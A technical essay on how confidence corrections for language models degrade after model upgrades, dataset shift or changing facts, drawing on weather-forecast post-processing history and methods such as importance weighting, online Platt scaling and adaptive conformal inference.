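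A weather service can have many years to build a record for one model. The Nested Grid Model ran for almost 24 years, from 27 March 1985 (Rogers, DiMego and Parrish, *Changes to the NCEP Regional Analysis and Forecast System (RAFS)*) to 3 March 2009 (National Weather Service, *Termination of the NGM and NGM-Based Products*, 2009). Rogers, DiMego and Parrish report that the service froze the model after August 1991 so that further changes would not disrupt the MOS equations.

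Language models, by contrast, often keep changing after release. A business may be able to keep using an older version for a while, but a developer who waited for two six-month seasons of data, as the MOS team did, might find that a newer model had replaced the old one before the correction was ready.

### How many new grades are needed

Language models have one advantage here, because a developer can collect 1,000 answers in an afternoon, whereas a weather service has to wait for the weather. With language models, the delay comes from grading the answers.

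The rule for when a group of questions needs its own correction, n > p(1 − p) / (p − q)², also applies to a new version of the model. *n* is the number of new grades, *p* is the new model's true accuracy at some confidence level, and *q* is the old correction's figure for that level. With *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.75, *n* must exceed 0.09/0.0225 = 4, so five new grades are enough to beat the old correction. Beating the raw confidence of 0.95 takes more than 0.09/0.0025 = 36. If the new model were right 77% of the time, two points above the old figure, a fresh estimate would need more than 440 grades to beat the old correction. This matches weather forecasting, where old data remained useful as long as the versions were similar.

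Adding the new grades to the old ones works badly after a large change to the model. Suppose 450 of 600 old answers given at 0.95 confidence were right, and 45 of 50 new ones are. The combined accuracy is 495/650, or 76%, well below the new model's 90%, because the old answers far outnumber the new ones.

Partial pooling gives the old record a limited weight. If accuracy at a given confidence typically changes by about 10 points between versions, the earlier formula gives the old figure the weight of about 18 answers:

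(45 + 18 × 0.75) / (50 + 18) = 0.86.

The developer has to know how much accuracy typically changes between versions, which requires graded answers from several past versions. With only one earlier version, the weight given to its record is a guess.

Platt scaling can use a version indicator like the one for weather models. The old model had a slope of 0.73 and an intercept of −1.00. If the developer keeps the slope and changes the intercept to 0.05, the curve corrects 0.95 to 0.90. The same change raises the corrected value for 0.75 from 0.45 to 0.70, and for 0.55 from 0.30 to 0.55. A few new grades at one confidence level thus update the whole curve. But this is right only if the new model is more accurate at every level in the way the curve assumes. If it has improved only on the easy questions to which it gives 0.95, the corrected values at lower confidence levels will be too high.

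### Does a correction carry over between versions?

There is little evidence on whether a correction fitted to one AI model still works after the model is replaced. One indirect example comes from AI systems that forecast real events. Platt scaling helped the system of Alur and colleagues but slightly harmed a later one based on GPT-5.1. The two systems answered different questions and differed in more than the underlying model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing the model.

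*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) comes closer to one. Its method trains a companion to estimate how likely a language model's answers are to be right, and reuses it on the same model at other stages of training. Across six pairs of stages, the companion still ranked answers well, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 9 and 12 percentage points, so its estimates could still be well off as probabilities.

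The companion was less dependable on models trained differently. It improved calibration and ranking at all three stages of one method, DCPO. With the method that rewards calibrated confidence through the Brier score, it helped early in training, but its effect became less consistent later. The paper suggests that larger changes in a model's internal representations can make transfer worse. Stages of one training run probably resemble each other more than two commercial releases do, so a correction may transfer less well when a company replaces its model.

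*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found signs of such internal change. It trained adapters, which are small additions to a model, to express confidence, using ten random seeds. The model's internal states differed more across the seeds at later stages of the model's training. The paper takes this to mean that a later model has more features an adapter could use to read confidence. An adapter trained on an early stage may therefore miss some of them.

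*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) studies predictors that estimate, partway through a multi-step task, whether an AI agent will succeed. It examines whether these predictors stay calibrated on a new agent system, and describes such transfer as "target-specific" even within a single benchmark.

Developers also can't assume that a newer version needs less correction. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how well three successive Llama models with 70 billion parameters reproduced patterns in human survey answers. The newest, Llama 3.3, got the direction of a relationship right in 71% of cases, compared with 93% for each of the older two. With only 14 cases, the exact ranking means little. Matching survey data is also a different skill from knowing when an answer is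 right. The paper concludes only that each release needs its own check.

### Asking the new model the old questions

A developer who has stored graded questions can ask the new model the same questions, much as a weather service runs a new model on past dates. The reference answers stay the same, as past weather observations do, but somebody has to grade the language model's new answers against them.

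A computer can grade multiple-choice answers and programs with tests immediately. A person may take 12 minutes to grade each long answer, as in the study by Peng and colleagues, so grading 1,000 answers would take 200 hours. But if the new model gives the same answer as the old one, the old grade still applies. If 700 of the 1,000 answers are unchanged, the developer has to grade only the other 300, which takes 60 hours. The developer still has to store the new confidence for all 1,000, because it may have changed even where the answer has not.

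The new model may also have trained on the old questions, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new ones. Weather models that solve physical equations mostly avoid this problem, since they do not memorise past weather. A developer can test for memorisation by writing fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the new model is right on 92% of the old questions at a confidence of 0.95, but on only 80% of the fresh ones, the correction should be based on the fresh questions.

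An automatic grader can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had older and newer versions of language models judge the same items. It also ran each version twice, because judges are not perfectly consistent even without an upgrade. The set of items ranked in the top 30% changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen models, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

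If a developer upgrades the judge and the answering model at the same time, a change in measured accuracy could come from either. Keeping the old judge for the comparison avoids this. If the old judge is no longer available, the developer has to regrade some of the old answers with the new one to see how much the grading standard has changed.

### Changes without a new name

A correction can become inaccurate even if the model stays the same, because raw confidence also depends on the wording of the request and the reasoning setting. For example, switching reasoning on in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reversed how token probabilities ranked right and wrong answers. A correction fitted with reasoning off would then tend to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

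Adding a tool can make an old correction wrong, just as replacing the model can. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on questions about recent events and is right 40% of the time, so its stated 90% is corrected to 40%. If the developer adds web search, the model might still state 90% but be right 80% of the time, and the corrected figure would be 40 points too low. The record therefore has to include the model's version, the wording of the request, the reasoning setting and the available tools, and the correction has to be checked again when any of them changes.

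A business that rents a model from another company may not know about every change to it. If the company alters the model without renaming it, the business's record will show the same name before and after. The business can look for such changes by asking the model the same set of questions every week. If the results change, the cause must be the model, its settings or chance.

The business can do part of this check without grading, by comparing the average raw confidence with last week's and measuring the share of answers that changed. Sampled answers vary even when the model stays the same, so the business first has to run the same version several times to measure the ordinary variation. It still has to grade some answers, because accuracy can change while the average confidence stays the same. If the true accuracy is 75%, grading about 300 answers estimates it to within five points, which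 is enough to detect the 15-point change in the example but not a change of two or three points.

### Running both versions before a switch

The service found the snow error of 2001 because it ran both versions of its model before switching. Dallavalle describes an earlier parallel run, a four-week trial in 1990 of planned changes to the Nested Grid Model. The changes had little effect on forecasts of temperature, rain and wind, but they made cloud forecasts worse because they altered the model's humidity high in the atmosphere. The MOS team refitted the cloud equations without that variable and put them into service before the model changed.

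The length and season of a trial matter, since a test in July would probably have missed the snow error. For a change planned in 2011, the NWS Meteorological Development Laboratory's *NAM MOS Parallel Evaluation 2011* (2011) compared the old and new versions at 335 stations over a full warm season and a full cool season. The new version made the corrected forecasts slightly too cool and dry, generally by less than 1 °F. This removed their advantage over the forecasts from another American model, but the laboratory saw no reason to delay the change.

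The effect of a switch also depends on how closely the correction fits the old model. When Antolik and Baker compared the two regional models from March to May 2006, the old equations lost up to 25% of their accuracy for temperature when applied to the new model's output, but never more than about 5% for the chance of rain. Each station had its own temperature equations, while the rain equations pooled stations across a region. Similarly, a language model developer with separate corrections for 50 subjects may have more to refit after an upgrade than one with a single curve.

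Because the losses were that large, the service kept Eta running after June 2006 solely to provide input for the MOS equations, and introduced new equations in December 2008. Keeping Eta running protected the corrected forecasts but used computing time, and forecasters could no longer see the model output behind those forecasts.

A company that uses a language model could run a similar trial. It would send a random sample of its customers' questions to both the old and new versions, show customers only the old version's answers, and grade both sets without telling the graders which version wrote which answer. It would fit a new correction on part of the new version's answers, then compare the Brier scores of the raw confidence, the old correction and the new correction on the rest. The old version's answers act as a control. If both versions do worse than expected from the stored record,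 the questions or the grading have probably changed.

This kind of trial tests an AI model less completely than it tests a weather model. A forecast doesn't change where the rain falls, but an AI's answer often affects what the customer asks next, so the new version is never tested on the conversations its own answers would have led to. An agent that sends emails or changes files can't repeat those actions for real, so its second run has to take place in a test environment.

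A company also can't keep an old version running if its supplier withdraws it. The company may then have to switch before the new correction is ready, and use either the new version's raw confidence or the old correction in the meantime. In the 1,000-answer example, the raw confidence would be better, but if the new version had improved less, the old correction would be better. A few dozen graded answers from the new version are usually enough to show which is better when the difference is as large as in the example.

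## When the questions or the world change

A correction can become wrong even if the model stays exactly the same, because users start to ask other questions or the right answers change. Statisticians call this dataset shift: the cases in the record differ from the cases that the correction now has to handle. It takes three main forms:

- **The mix of questions changes.** Users ask more often about drug doses, but the model is right on each kind of question as often as before.
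- **The base rate changes.** Fewer answers are right, but the right answers still get the same spread of confidence scores as before, and so do the wrong ones.
- **The relation between confidence and correctness changes.** A health authority revises its recommended doses, so an answer that was right last year is wrong today, at the same confidence.

Take the earlier record of 1,000 answers with a raw confidence of 0.90. The model was right on 85% of the 800 geography answers and 35% of the 200 drug-dose answers, so the correction turned 0.90 into 0.75. Now a clinic starts to use the model, and half the questions are about drug doses. The true accuracy is

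0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60,

but the correction still gives 0.75. If a check costs €3 and a missed error €10, users check nothing, because they assume a 25% chance of error. The real chance is 40%, so they lose €4 per answer when checking everything would have cost €3.

A pure change in the base rate is easier to repair. In the other invented batch, 620 of 1,000 answers were right, and answers with a raw confidence of 0.95 were right 75% of the time. That group held 73% of all right answers and 39% of all wrong ones. If the base rate falls to 40% and those two shares stay the same, the accuracy at 0.95 becomes

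0.4 × 0.73 / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.39) = 0.55.

The developer can find the new base rate without grading any answers, because the share of answers at 0.95 falls from 60% to 53%, and only a base rate of 40% would produce that share. The method would detect no change in the clinic, because every answer there has the same score.

### Reweighting the old record

Importance weighting repairs a change in the mix by counting some old answers more than others. Let *L(x)* be the average loss of a correction, such as its Brier score, on questions of kind *x*. Its average loss on the new questions is

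Σ P_new(x) L(x) = Σ P_old(x) w(x) L(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The two sides are equal because *P_old* cancels. A developer who gives each old answer the weight *w* and minimises the weighted loss therefore fits the correction that suits the new mix. In the clinic, the weights are 0.5/0.8 for geography and 0.5/0.2 for drug doses:

| Subject | Graded answers | Right | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted right |
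|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 800 | 680 | 0.625 | 500 | 425 |
| Drug doses | 200 | 70 | 2.5 | 500 | 175 |

The weighted record has 600 right answers out of 1,000, so the correction becomes 0.60, which is the true accuracy. The estimate is also noisier, because half of it now depends on only 200 answers. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is 640 here, so the 1,000 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 640 unweighted ones would.

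The repaired correction is still 25 points too low for geography and 25 points too high for drug doses. Separate corrections, 85% for geography and 35% for drug doses, would not have needed repair, because they are right whatever the mix of questions.

If the questions carry no subject labels, the developer can train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a question's weight is *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the classifier's probability that the question is new. For a drug-dose question, *c* is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, which again gives a weight of 2.5.

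Weighting fails for a new kind of question. If the clinic's accountant starts asking about tax, *P_old* is zero for those questions, and the record has no tax answers to weight. Weighting also fails when the relation *L(x)* changes, because the derivation assumes it stays the same. Suppose new guidelines cut the accuracy on drug doses from 35% to 20%. The questions look the same as before, so the weights and the correction don't change.

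No method that uses only ungraded questions can get around this. Afrin and Shihab prove it with two hypothetical worlds that have identical questions and confidence scores. In one, 25% of the answers are right, and in the other, 75% are. A method without grades must give the same estimate in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

### An audit of corrections on new tasks

Corrections can fail on unfamiliar data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as increasingly distorted images. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data did not keep the classifiers well calibrated on the shifted data.

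In a 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections to a language model's confidence in judging answers carry over from one task to another. They had a small Qwen model answer 40 questions from each of eight tasks, including school mathematics, programming, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters then stated the probability that each answer was correct. For each of these judges, the researchers fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 answers from each of the other seven, for a total of 448 transfers. They set aside the other 16 graded answers from each new task to test the effect of a few fresh grades.

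| Correction | Graded answers used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling adjusted for a new base rate | 24 from the old task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
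| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating with 16 grades from the new task worked better than using 168 from other tasks. But the corrections mostly removed extreme overconfidence, and even the best method only lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

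That probably also explains why temperature scaling transferred better to new tasks than Platt scaling. A temperature above 1 only pulls probabilities towards 50%. Platt scaling also has an intercept, which is fitted to the accuracy of the answers on the old task and may be wrong for the new one. In a fifth of the fits, the Platt curve was almost flat, so it gave nearly every new answer a probability close to the old task's accuracy.

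Importance weighting changed nothing on the real tasks, and the researchers checked why. They first tested it on an artificial shift where weighting had to help, and it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the exact weights did. On the real tasks, their classifier typically separated old questions from new ones without error. The two sets of texts did not overlap, so no old question was similar enough to the new ones to justify extra weight. After the researchers capped extreme weights, the remaining ones were almost equal.

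An old correction is less useful and riskier for a better judge. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from the old task made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 new grades still improved the average Brier score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge, had a much better raw score of 0.232. The old correction worsened it by 0.052, and 16 new grades improved it by the same amount. One judge is limited evidence, and individual results are noisy with 40 questions per task, but the advantage of new grades persisted when another small model wrote the answers.

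### Agreement in place of grades

If fresh grades are hard to get, a developer might fit the correction on data that is easier to collect. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between two answers. The model answers each question twice, and the record stores the first answer's raw confidence and a 1 if the second answer matches it, or a 0 if not. A single match provides little information about one question, but isotonic regression can learn from many questions what share of first answers with a given score are matched. Afterwards, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

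The study tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and six of them also on three sets of general questions. It used 1,000 questions from each set, with 40% of them for fitting. It corrected either the token probability or the output of a classifier trained to predict agreement from the model's activations.

Then it moved the corrections. For language, it took mathematics problems in eight languages, divided them in four ways, such as Romance languages against the rest, and fitted on each side in turn. For subject, it moved corrections between the two mathematics sets and among the three question sets. The figures are the expected calibration error (ECE), measured against correct answers:

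| Confidence | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, raw | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Classifier, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

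The corrected token probability was the best single-answer method on general questions from the same set, but on the other mathematics set it was worse than no correction. Changing the language did less damage, perhaps because the problems were of the same kind. The classifier's performance fell less than the corrected token probability's when the questions changed, so a score that carries more information may transfer better. Agreement among 100 new answers performed as well as before because it has no fitted part that could go out of date, but it requires 100 answers to every question.

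The method has a mathematically guaranteed bound on its calibration error. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/6), where *n* is the number of fitting questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee covers only agreement, so a model that repeats the same mistake looks reliable. It no longer holds when new questions come from a different source than the fitting questions.

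### Heat records and other rare weather

Weather services face a shift of this kind whenever the weather goes outside the range of past observations. Most corrections assume a stable relation between forecasts and observations, as *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) states for its own method and its competitors. Because a correction is fitted mostly to ordinary days, it then has to extrapolate that relation to days that hardly occur in the data.

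In the earlier EMOS example, the corrected mean was 0.6 + 0.95 × the ensemble mean. This formula lowers a forecast of 22 °C by half a degree and a forecast of 40 °C by 1.4 °C, whether or not the model's forecasts are too warm in extreme heat. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) cites the suspicion that correction can harm forecasts of extremes by pulling them towards the average in this way.

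A global test on the year 2022 found a different error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land before and after EMOS. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. For forecasts three days ahead, they divided the number of hot events by the number that the forecast probabilities implied:

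| Event | Raw ensemble | After EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter than 90% of past values | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Hotter than any past value | 1.48 | 0.72 |

The raw ensemble gave record temperatures too little probability, and the corrected ensemble gave them too much. For every 100 records the corrected probabilities implied, only 72 occurred. Wessel and colleagues suspect the normal distribution was the cause, because its upper tail was too heavy here. The corrected forecasts seemed well calibrated over all temperatures, so an overall check would not have revealed the fault.

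The correction still improved the Brier score for records by 14% and cut the share of records above every ensemble member from around 40% to between 9% and 16%. Two machine-learned ensembles did even better without any correction, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.97 for records.

Corrections have had mixed results in individual heat waves. In the June 2021 heat wave in western North America, the corrections tested in *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) broadly matched the raw forecast's errors, though not in fine detail. When temperatures in Japan passed 39 °C on 30 June 2022, the corrected forecasts in *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) were still too cool, because the underlying weather model had predicted too little heat for the correction to make up the difference.

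*From research to applications* (Taillardat and Mestre, 2020) describes how Météo-France enabled its quantile regression forest to forecast temperatures beyond the record by fitting it to the errors of the ensemble mean instead of the observed temperatures. If the record high is 38 °C, the ensemble mean is now 41 °C, and its errors on similar days ranged from −2 to +2 °C, the forecast covers 39 to 43 °C. The change improved forecasts of heat and cold waves, and improved the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by about 7%. The method works only if the errors in unprecedented heat resemble those on ordinary hot days.

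Giving extreme days more weight in the fit can make the corrected forecasts predict extremes too often. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) show this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, using wind at 124 British stations. When they weighted each case by the strength of the observed wind, the CRPS on very windy days improved by 26%. But the corrected forecasts predicted strong wind far too often, and the Brier score for strong wind over all days was 18% worse. The weighted score is improper because it gives little weight to false alarms on calm days.

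A proper alternative adds up the CRPS only over wind speeds above a chosen threshold, on both calm and windy days. Fitting the correction with this score improved forecasts of extremes but made forecasts of ordinary wind somewhat worse. A service can reduce the trade-off by blending this correction with one fitted with the full CRPS.

### Weather regimes and a warming climate

Meteorologists use "regime" for a large-scale weather pattern that persists for days or weeks, such as a phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores. A forecast model may make different errors in different regimes. If one regime lasts all winter, a correction fitted on the previous winter can be wrong for months. The weather service can include the regime as a predictor in the correction. The same paper on extreme wind cites a 2021 study in which this improved wind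 forecasts at the extremes.

However, dividing the record by regime leaves less data for each fit. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* found that, for rain in four European cities, fitting only on data from the matching season lost more from the smaller sample than it gained from the closer match. The method used 1,500 to 3,000 days of data per city.

A warming climate is largely a change in the mix of days, with hot ones becoming more common. A weather model starts from today's observations, so its forecasts warm along with the world. If the model is always 2 °C too cold, adding 2 °C remains the right correction. A base-rate forecast does not adjust this way, because it uses only past weather.

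Warming may also change the relation between forecasts and outcomes. The model that was 3 °C too cool in Cordoba miscalculated the flow of heat and moisture between ground and air. If hotter summers dry out the soil more often, such errors may become more frequent, and a correction fitted on wetter decades would be too small.

### Updating as outcomes arrive

A forecaster who keeps receiving outcomes can keep refitting. The simplest way is to use a sliding window of only the latest cases. In the clinic example, a window of 300 graded answers gives 67.5% after 150 grades from the new mix, halfway between the old 75% and the true 60%. A window of 50 contains only answers from the new mix after 50 grades, but chance alone then typically moves the estimate by 7 points. Vannitsem and colleagues add that a window covering only the current season and perhaps a few earlier ones may contain no extreme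 weather.

Online Platt scaling adjusts the curve a little after every outcome. Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a version in 2023. In its plainest form, with *p* as the corrected confidence and η as a small step size, the update is

b ← b + η(y − p)

w ← w + η(y − p) × logit(s).

Suppose the correction lowers a raw confidence of 0.90 to 0.75, and the step size η is 0.05. A wrong answer then lowers the corrected value to 0.71, and a right one raises it to 0.76. The increases and decreases balance when three in four answers are right. Gupta and Ramdas use a more refined step and prove that, for any sequence of outcomes, the average log loss approaches that of the best single Platt curve chosen with hindsight. But if the world changes halfway through, even the best single curve may be poor.

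Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. On a multiple-choice question the set might be "A or C", and the aim might be that 90% of the sets contain the right answer. A setting α_t fixes how large a risk of missing it the next set may take, and each outcome changes that setting:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(0.10 − miss_t),

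where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if not. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Whatever the outcomes, starting from a setting of 0.10, the share of misses after *T* questions differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT).

This comes to 18 points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 points after 10,000. With a larger γ, the method reacts faster, but the sets grow and shrink more. The guarantee does not make the sets useful, because a method that listed every option for nine of every ten questions and no options for the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of the time.

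In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated in the long run, even when an opponent who knows the method but not the random draw chooses the weather. No fixed rule can guarantee this. An opponent who sees each forecast can choose rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and sunshine otherwise, which makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 points.

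Their forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather whatsoever, so its forecasts may be no more useful than the base rate.

### The first cases after a change

All these guarantees are about long-run averages. Suppose corrected confidence has matched accuracy over 9,900 answers, and then the mix of questions changes. The next 100 users see 75% confidence, but only 60% of their answers are right. Averaged over all 10,000 answers, the gap is 0.15 points, which is too small to notice and doesn't break the guarantee, even though those 100 users saw a figure that was 15 points too high.

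If adaptive conformal inference produces sets that miss too often in the week after a change, it can bring the average miss rate back to 10% by producing larger sets in the following weeks. This later correction doesn't help a patient whose dose was wrong in the first week.

Late outcomes lengthen this exposed period. If a tax office rules on returns after 90 days and a firm prepares 100 a day, the firm sends out 9,000 returns before the first outcome reaches its record and any updating rule can use it.

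Early outcomes can also mislead. A forecaster might have 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of the year, with 30 of the events happening, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions are settled, all with a yes. A correction fitted to only those questions would imply that these events always happen. The forecaster has to wait for the deadline or keep the open questions in the calculation.

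Unlike rain, people respond to forecasts. Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims that a model is at least 95% confident are valid, and 950 of 1,000 such claims are valid. Fraudsters then learn which wording makes the model that confident and submit 100 false claims. The share of valid claims falls to 950 out of 1,100, or 86%, and keeps falling as more fraudsters learn the wording. Foster and Vohra's theorem covers opponents like these, but only if the insurer learns whether each claim was valid, which fraudsters try to prevent. Randomly auditing paid claims would reveal some of the missing outcomes.

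### Alarms, and when to withhold a number

The easiest alarm to run monitors the questions and the raw confidence scores, which requires no grading. It would detect the clinic's drug-dose questions within a day. It can't detect new dosing guidelines, because they change neither the questions nor the scores, and it may also be triggered by harmless changes. In the judge audit, the distance between the old and new confidence scores did not reliably predict how well a correction would work on the new task.

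Comparing accuracy on the old and new tasks was not dependable either. A correction must be wrong by at least the gap between its average confidence and the true accuracy, so in the clinic the error is at least 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. But a correction can be badly wrong even when accuracy is the same on both tasks. Suppose half the answers on the old task have a confidence of 25% and half 75%, and those figures are right. If the doubtful answers on the new task are right 75% of the time and the confident ones 25%, overall accuracy is still 50%, but every figure is off by 50 points. Across the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the damage from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Afrin and Shihab found only one reliable signal, the Brier score of the raw confidence on a few graded answers from the new task.

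An alarm based on grades has to allow for repeated checking. Someone who runs an ordinary test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* avoids this with a calculation that resembles a bet. Start with a stake of 1. To test whether a stated 75% has really become 60%, multiply the stake by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 after each right answer and by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 after each wrong one. If 75% is correct, the bet is fair, because

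0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1,

and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. If the true figure is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 60 graded answers on average. A company that grades one answer in 20 would by then have sent out 1,200.

Until new grades arrive, any percentage the developer displays for a kind of question missing from the record, such as the accountant's tax questions, is a guess. Displaying "no graded answers of this kind" is more accurate. Going back to the raw confidence is no safer, since its errors were the reason for the correction. Once 60 new answers have been graded, 36 of them as right, the developer can show a range of 48% to 72% for accuracy.

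Withholding a confidence figure can also cost users money. A user who sees no figure for 1,000 geography answers may spend €3,000 checking them all. If shown the correct figure of 85%, the user would check none and lose €1,500 to missed errors. An alarm about drug doses is therefore a reason to withdraw the figure for drug doses but keep the one for geography if recent grades still support it.
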